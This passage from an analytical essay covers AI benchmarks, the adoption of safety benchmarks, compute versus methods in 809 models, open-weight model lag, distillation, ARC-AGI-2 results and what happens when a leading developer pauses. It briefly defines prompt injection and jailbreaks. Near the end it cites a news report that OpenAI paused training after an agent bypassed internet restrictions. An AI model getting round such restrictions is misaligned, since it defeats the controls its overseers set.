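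Neither claim fits both cases. Competition on shared tasks led fairly directly to reasoning training but only indirectly to few-shot learning. We also can't tell from two successes what the field missed, because there is no history to trace for an ability that nobody developed.

### Shared tasks for AI safety

If a good benchmark can attract many researchers, people who worry about AI safety could use one to bring more of them to their problems. Lotfi and colleagues doubt that this would work as it did for image recognition. People can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but they disagree about what makes a system safe or aligned with human values. A contest would speed up work on whichever definition became popular first.

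That objection is stronger for some kinds of safety than for others. There is no agreed test for whether a model is "aligned with human values", but a prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks a model into following a stranger's instructions, either succeeds or fails. A benchmark can count successful attacks about as objectively as ImageNet counts misclassified images, though it can include only attacks that somebody has thought of.

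A safety score may also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks and on tests of general ability. On many of the safety benchmarks, the more capable models did best. A group can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model, which it probably wanted to do anyway. Work that was already popular then gets labelled as safety work, and the benchmark draws nobody to anything new. Ren and colleagues want safety research to concentrate on measures that don't rise automatically with ability.

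People also have to use the benchmark. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined the adoption of 31 safety benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The benchmarks covered prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. The study compared them with 382 other papers on the same topics.

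Researchers cited the safety benchmark papers at about the same rate as other safety papers, although the benchmarks' code received more stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub. On this evidence, publishing a safety benchmark leads to no more follow-up research than publishing any other safety paper. However, citations are a poor measure of use, since Ott's team found that only a small fraction of the papers that cite a dataset report results on it.

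Among the 31 benchmarks, the best predictor of citations was the fame of the authors. A paper's citations per day had a correlation of 0.71 with the h-index (a measure of how often a researcher's work is cited) of its most prominent author. Benchmarks with code that ran had significantly more citations than those with no accessible code, but Chu and colleagues found no link between citations and how well the code was written. Only 39 per cent of the benchmarks came with code that ran without changes, even for testers who were willing to spend four hours on it.

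The finding about working code fits the earlier account that groups join when an attempt takes little effort. If the link is causal, a funder could increase the use of a safety benchmark by paying someone to keep its code running. The finding about fame is harder to act on. Chu and colleagues say they can't tell whether well-known researchers publish better benchmarks or attract attention whatever they publish.

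Companies gain little publicity from safety scores. None of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements tested for bias, harmful behaviour or resistance to attack. Developers report some of these results in the longer technical documents that accompany a model, but Baack and colleagues left those documents out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that three of the 11 releases reported BBQ, a test of social bias, and that two of those three reported no other bias test. A company that tops a coding benchmark can use the result to sell a coding tool. Until customers or regulators create similar demand for safety scores, safety benchmarks will depend more on researchers who already care about the subject.

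### How to find out whether a benchmark causes a shift

A better study would follow similar subfields before and after one of them gets a benchmark. Suppose two subfields each publish 40 papers a year. Three years after one gets a benchmark, it publishes 100 a year and the other publishes 70. The second subfield shows roughly how much the first would have grown without the benchmark, so the benchmark's estimated effect is 30 of the 60 papers a year that the first subfield added.

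That estimate is reliable only if the two subfields would have grown at similar rates without the benchmark. People tend to build benchmarks for problems that look ready for progress, so the first subfield may have been about to grow faster anyway. Similar growth in earlier years would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out. A funder could solve the problem by preparing benchmarks for 40 subfields, releasing 20 chosen at random and holding back the other 20 for three years.

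Researchers might also move from subfields still waiting for a benchmark to those that have one. If ten papers' worth of work moved this way, the difference in paper counts between the two groups would grow by 20, even though nobody had done any extra research. The study would therefore have to track what individual authors had worked on before. It should also count papers on nearby questions that the benchmark leaves out, since a drop there would be the clearest sign of the narrowing that Koch and Peterson describe.

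The dates of the scores would help show whether a benchmark or a successful method drew groups to a task. Groups that arrive while every score is still poor probably came for the benchmark, while those that arrive only after one entry has jumped ahead, as in vision after 2012, more likely came for the method. Some of the 40 subfields could come from AI safety, with half of their benchmarks designed so that larger models don't automatically do better.

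## Whether fast copying keeps rival developers level

Rivals can copy a developer that tops a leaderboard by reading its papers, hiring its researchers or training on its model's answers. If they do this quickly enough, no lead should last long. On the compute view, leads will last anyway, because the richest developer stays as far ahead as before when everyone adopts the same technique.

The most detailed evidence on whether copying keeps rivals level comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They estimated how much of the difference in scores among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 came from compute, from improvements shared across the field, and from methods particular to one company.

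### Compute and methods in 809 models

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score *s* is the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*). Mertens and colleagues counted training compute as six calculations per parameter per token of training text. The period effect measures how much better models did than models from the first year of the data that used the same compute. The developer effect compares a company's models with small developers' models of the same compute and date. The remainder is specific to each model.

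Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. That raises a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent, but a score of 80 per cent only to 90.

Between the first year of the data and the last nine months, shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds, nearly as much as the 0.79 from a tenfold increase in compute. That is enough to lift a model from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent with no extra compute. A developer would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute, or 10^(0.69/0.79), to get the same rise from compute alone.

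Every major developer used compute more efficiently than small developers did, with estimates ranging from 2.3 times as efficiently for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. After allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

At the frontier, growth in compute outweighed all of this. The best model in the first year of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 per cent. The best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 per cent and used about 5,000 times the compute. The extra compute accounts for a rise of 2.9 in log-odds, shared progress for 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta for 0.3. These add up to 3.9, but the actual rise was 2.5 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of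 frontier performance to compute and expect developers without it to fall behind.

Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute used for the smallest model to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company methods contributing about equally. On these figures, better methods help a developer reach earlier scores with less compute, but do much less to help it match the current best.

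### What the estimate leaves out

Mertens and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains, averaging its contribution over every order in which the factors could be added to the equation. Compute explains 32 per cent of the variation among all 809 models, and shared progress explains only 3 to 10 per cent, depending on the sample. Sharing could still have been important, because a method that every developer uses, such as the transformer, explains none of the differences between their models, however much it improved them all. The period effect can capture a shared method only if it came into wide use after 2022, and the transformer was already standard by then.

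The period effect also stopped rising. It was 0.70 for models from late 2023 and the first half of 2024, and 0.69 for later ones. Either shared methods stopped improving in mid-2024 or, more likely, a three-step average over hundreds of mostly small models is too crude to show when the methods improved.

The 5,000-fold growth in compute depends on starting from Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, about 26 times as many as Llama 2 70B. Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be about 190-fold, which would add 1.8 in log-odds instead of 2.9. Compute would still contribute more than twice as much as shared progress, but the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's estimate.

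Some of the company "secret sauce" is probably copied. Mertens and colleagues count the use of a teacher model as a company effect, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text from OpenAI's models. A student model's compute total leaves out the compute that went into its teacher. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model behind the 50-fold saving, by cutting down a larger model of its own and distilling the original into what remained. Its total also covers only that last step.

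The data end in March 2025. They also exclude ten reasoning models because outsiders don't know how much compute such models use while answering. So the study leaves out most of what happened after DeepSeek copied the idea behind o1-preview. When Mertens and colleagues included the ten models, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor.

### How far behind open-weight models are

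Many developers with little compute release open weights, so the lag of open-weight models is the best available measure of how far followers trail. Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track this lag for general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures it for hacking skills alone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, includes a newer cyber figure.

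| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available each day | General | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| DeepSeek's own scores, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 2 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 |

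Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. This rule is lenient towards open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

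Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the index when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on best estimates, but the uncertainty in each score is larger than the two-point difference. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

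CAISI estimates a model's ability with a method from educational testing, which assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). Using results from tests in five fields, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with models only two months old.

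The two results differ partly because CAISI used tests that developers could not have practised on. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* also found, using other tests, that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

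Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three tests account for most of CAISI's gap: PortBench, a hacking test that CAISI ran only in part on V4 Pro, and ARC-AGI-2 with unofficial scoring. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't choose them to make DeepSeek look bad. But both CAISI and Epoch AI run models in simple software, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. Brand thinks better testing would show that open models are closer than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks it would show they are further behind.

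To test cyber skills, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese developer Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. It warns that these results don't cover other abilities or show whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking skill that closed models made in April 2026.

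These lags all measure the time between public releases. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), from Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models, says Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a leader holds a model back for three months and a follower releases immediately, a four-month gap between releases means a seven-month gap in what the two can build. Lambert thinks this delay is the biggest reason Chinese developers appear to stay at the frontier.

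Some readers already think the gap has closed, whatever its true size. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only the newest American models. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that K3 had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months.

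### Training on a rival's outputs

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term distillation originally referred only to training a student model to match the teacher's probabilities for each word.

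The lags allow a rough check on Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves a follower several-fold in compute. If the leaders' effective compute, which combines compute and efficiency, grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be 12 months behind. With a four-month lag, the leader has only 2.2 times the follower's effective compute, so the follower would have to get about 4.6 times as much from each unit of compute. With an eight-month lag, it would have to get 2.2 times as much. Both figures fit Epoch AI's guess, but the follower's advantage could also come from its own ideas, and it would be smaller if the leaders' unreleased models were counted.

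Direct evidence shows that the savings from distillation vary with the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the savings in pre-training compute were several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and more than a hundredfold on mathematics problems. A follower that copies one skill can therefore look much closer to the leader than it is overall. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of how its developers trained it, so it reduced the text they needed by at most a factor of six.

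Small students lose much of the teacher's ability. The distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9 per cent of AIME problems, against R1's 79.8. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) found that the possible mismatch between a very strong teacher and a weak student, which had worried some researchers, did not consistently outweigh the benefit of a better teacher. A leader therefore probably can't stop rivals from copying its model just by making it much better than theirs.

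Distillation seems to work best as a first step before reinforcement learning. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found that a distilled model reasoned more flexibly, and was more likely to try several approaches, than the base model or versions of it trained only by reinforcement learning. But *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra, says developers use copied text mainly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the larger gains. The essay says Zyphra itself distils largely because hiring human experts to write the same material is slow and expensive.

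GLM-5.3 supports this account. Z.ai kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and improved it entirely through further training, with more practice environments and more compute. Lambert argues that a developer can't distil environments, or the software to run them at scale, from a rival's answers. But he reports that American data companies now sell such environments to Chinese developers, which would be another kind of copying that counting exchanges with Claude would miss.

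Copying a rival's model may not transfer all of its skills. In a joint test by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a benchmark of attacks on the Chrome browser, while the leading American models scored 76. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers, as a White House adviser alleged. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so those answers would have taught K3 little about it. This could explain K3's low score, but so could Moonshot putting less effort into hacking.

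A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

### Three routes to a score on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Entrants in a public contest, an individual using commercial models, and the large developers all attempted the puzzles within a few months. The table gives results that ARC Prize published.

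| Entrant | Date | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, best score in the Kaggle contest | November 2025 | 24 | $0.20 | Private puzzles, no internet, 12 hours on four modest chips |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54 | $16 | Semi-private puzzles |
| Johan Land's system | January 2026 | 73 | $39 | Semi-private puzzles, several commercial models together |
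| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 85 | $14 | Semi-private puzzles |

Contestants couldn't use the best models because the contest rules denied their programs an internet connection. More than a thousand teams took part, and the best team scored less than half as high as GPT-5.2 Pro did a month later. But GPT-5.2 Pro cost about 80 times as much to run per puzzle and was tested on a different set of puzzles, so the scores don't show whose methods were better. ARC Prize calls that set semi-private because companies run their models on it through their own servers and could in principle have seen the puzzles.

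Land's result is more relevant to copying. He had no frontier model of his own. His program used GPT-5.2 and models from other companies to try many solutions and compare them, and it beat GPT-5.2 Pro by 19 points. An outsider with access to the leaders' models could hold the record for a few weeks, until Google released a better model. Companies make this possible by selling access to their models, and they can prevent it by ending that access.

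DeepSeek, a follower with its own model, did worse. In CAISI's tests that spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on the semi-private puzzles, which were hard to practise for. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79, so V4 Pro was 33 points behind the best model. These figures don't belong in the table because CAISI averages its scores differently from ARC Prize.

### Whether a small lead matters

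ARC-AGI-2 scores rose in steps, and a slightly higher score soon followed each record. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had given a general reason to expect this, which is roughly as follows.

1. For most goals, a slightly worse version is easier to build than the full version.
2. When many people pursue a goal, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody builds the worse version first.
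3. Many people are trying to build powerful AI.

Christiano concluded that a slightly less capable system will precede each very capable one, so AI will transform the economy gradually. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year.

If progress comes in small steps and many developers are taking them, the leader should never be far ahead, provided its rivals can afford the next step. Thousands of people could afford to work on an image classifier in 2013, but only a handful of companies can pay for a frontier model today. Progress can also come in large steps. Christiano names nuclear weapons as the best counterexample to small steps, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material and then releases far more energy than any chemical explosive. AI benchmark scores have also jumped suddenly, though a model's score can jump without a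 similar jump in its usefulness.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even if AI progress is gradual, a short lead can give one group enough power to overcome all the others. As progress accelerates, a lead of the same number of months represents more progress. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of research at the old speed.

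Christiano could reply that followers would have AI researchers too, only slightly worse ones. That reply is weaker if the leader also has more chips, because it could then run more copies of its better researcher. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the speedup from using AI in AI research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected the speedup to grow within a few years, possibly widening the gap between leader and followers even if each side's share of compute stayed the same.

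Christiano and Kokotajlo are partly answering different questions. Christiano asks how closely one system resembles the next, while Kokotajlo asks what a group can do with the difference. A lead of 8 points on Epoch AI's index might matter little for writing software but be decisive for breaking into a rival's computers, if the leader's system is just capable enough to get past the rival's defences.

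### What happens when a leader pauses

Each measured lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level and a follower's model matching it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two differ if the follower's speed changes, which might happen if the leader pauses.

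As an illustration, imagine a leader four months ahead of followers who normally progress as fast as it does. If the leader stops and the followers keep their speed, the lead is gone in four months. If half of the followers' progress came from copying the leader, and copying ends on the day of the pause, they continue at half speed and need eight. With a lead of *L* months and a copied share *c*, the time is

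*L* / (1 − *c*)

A copied share of a quarter gives 5.3 months, and a share of three quarters gives 16.

Eight months is probably too long, because followers can still copy the work the leader did before it paused. When the pause begins, they have four months of its progress left to copy. If they can copy at their usual pace until they draw level, the lead lasts four months and they slow down only afterwards. If they can copy only the first half of that progress, they cover that half in two months and the rest at half speed in another four, so the lead lasts six months. For the lead to last closer to eight months, the leader would also have to restrict access to the models it had already released.

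For a single company, the lead used in the formula should be its lead over its closest rivals, not over open-weight models. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model, and the three scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index. If any one of them had paused, the other two would have passed it with their next releases, and the followers would still have had two leaders to copy.

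A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for more capable models, took effect that same month, on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. With rivals less than two points away, Anthropic would rarely have to pause under the new condition.

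If all the leading developers paused at once, they would have only the followers to worry about. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to having outside evaluators. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

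If the American companies paused together and Chinese developers did not, the formula implies that Chinese developers would catch up in roughly four to eight months if nothing is copied. This estimate uses the lags that Epoch AI and CAISI measured for general ability. The American companies' unreleased models might add a few months. A longer pause would need either Chinese agreement or good evidence that the followers can't progress quickly without someone to copy.

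A brief pause uses up little of a lead of several months. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes stopping one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks that August. Even if all its progress had stopped, the pause would have shortened a four-month lead by about an eighth.

### Measurements of the copied share

A follower could measure the value of distillation by training the same base model twice with equal compute, once with a rival's outputs and once without. If the first version scored 69 per cent on MMLU-Pro and the second 50, the outputs would have raised the score as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute, according to the coefficient that Mertens and colleagues estimated. The follower would have to repeat the test for several skills, because the compute saved differs so much between mathematics and science questions. It would then have to finish both versions with reinforcement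 learning to check whether that removed the difference.

Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can watch what happens when a leader cuts off access to its models. For example, Anthropic might block a follower's accounts, after which the follower's monthly gain on private coding tests falls from four points to two, while its gain in hacking, where Claude's answers were never available, stays at one point. This would suggest that about half of its coding progress had depended on Claude, provided that nothing else slowed its coding work at the same time. A long pause in training at the frontier would allow a similar comparison. OpenAI began a pause of unknown length in September 2026, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

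Copied methods leave fewer traces than copied text. For each technique in a follower's model, researchers would need to find out whether the follower had read about it, hired someone who knew it or discovered it independently. They would then need to retrain a smaller model without the technique to see how much it contributed. If the leader and the follower had both taken a technique from an academic paper, it would count as shared progress.

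Measuring the length of the lead requires better dates. Developers could give an outside evaluator each model's private test scores on the day it finishes training, for publication a year later. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could keep this record, but the measurement would also require records from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot.
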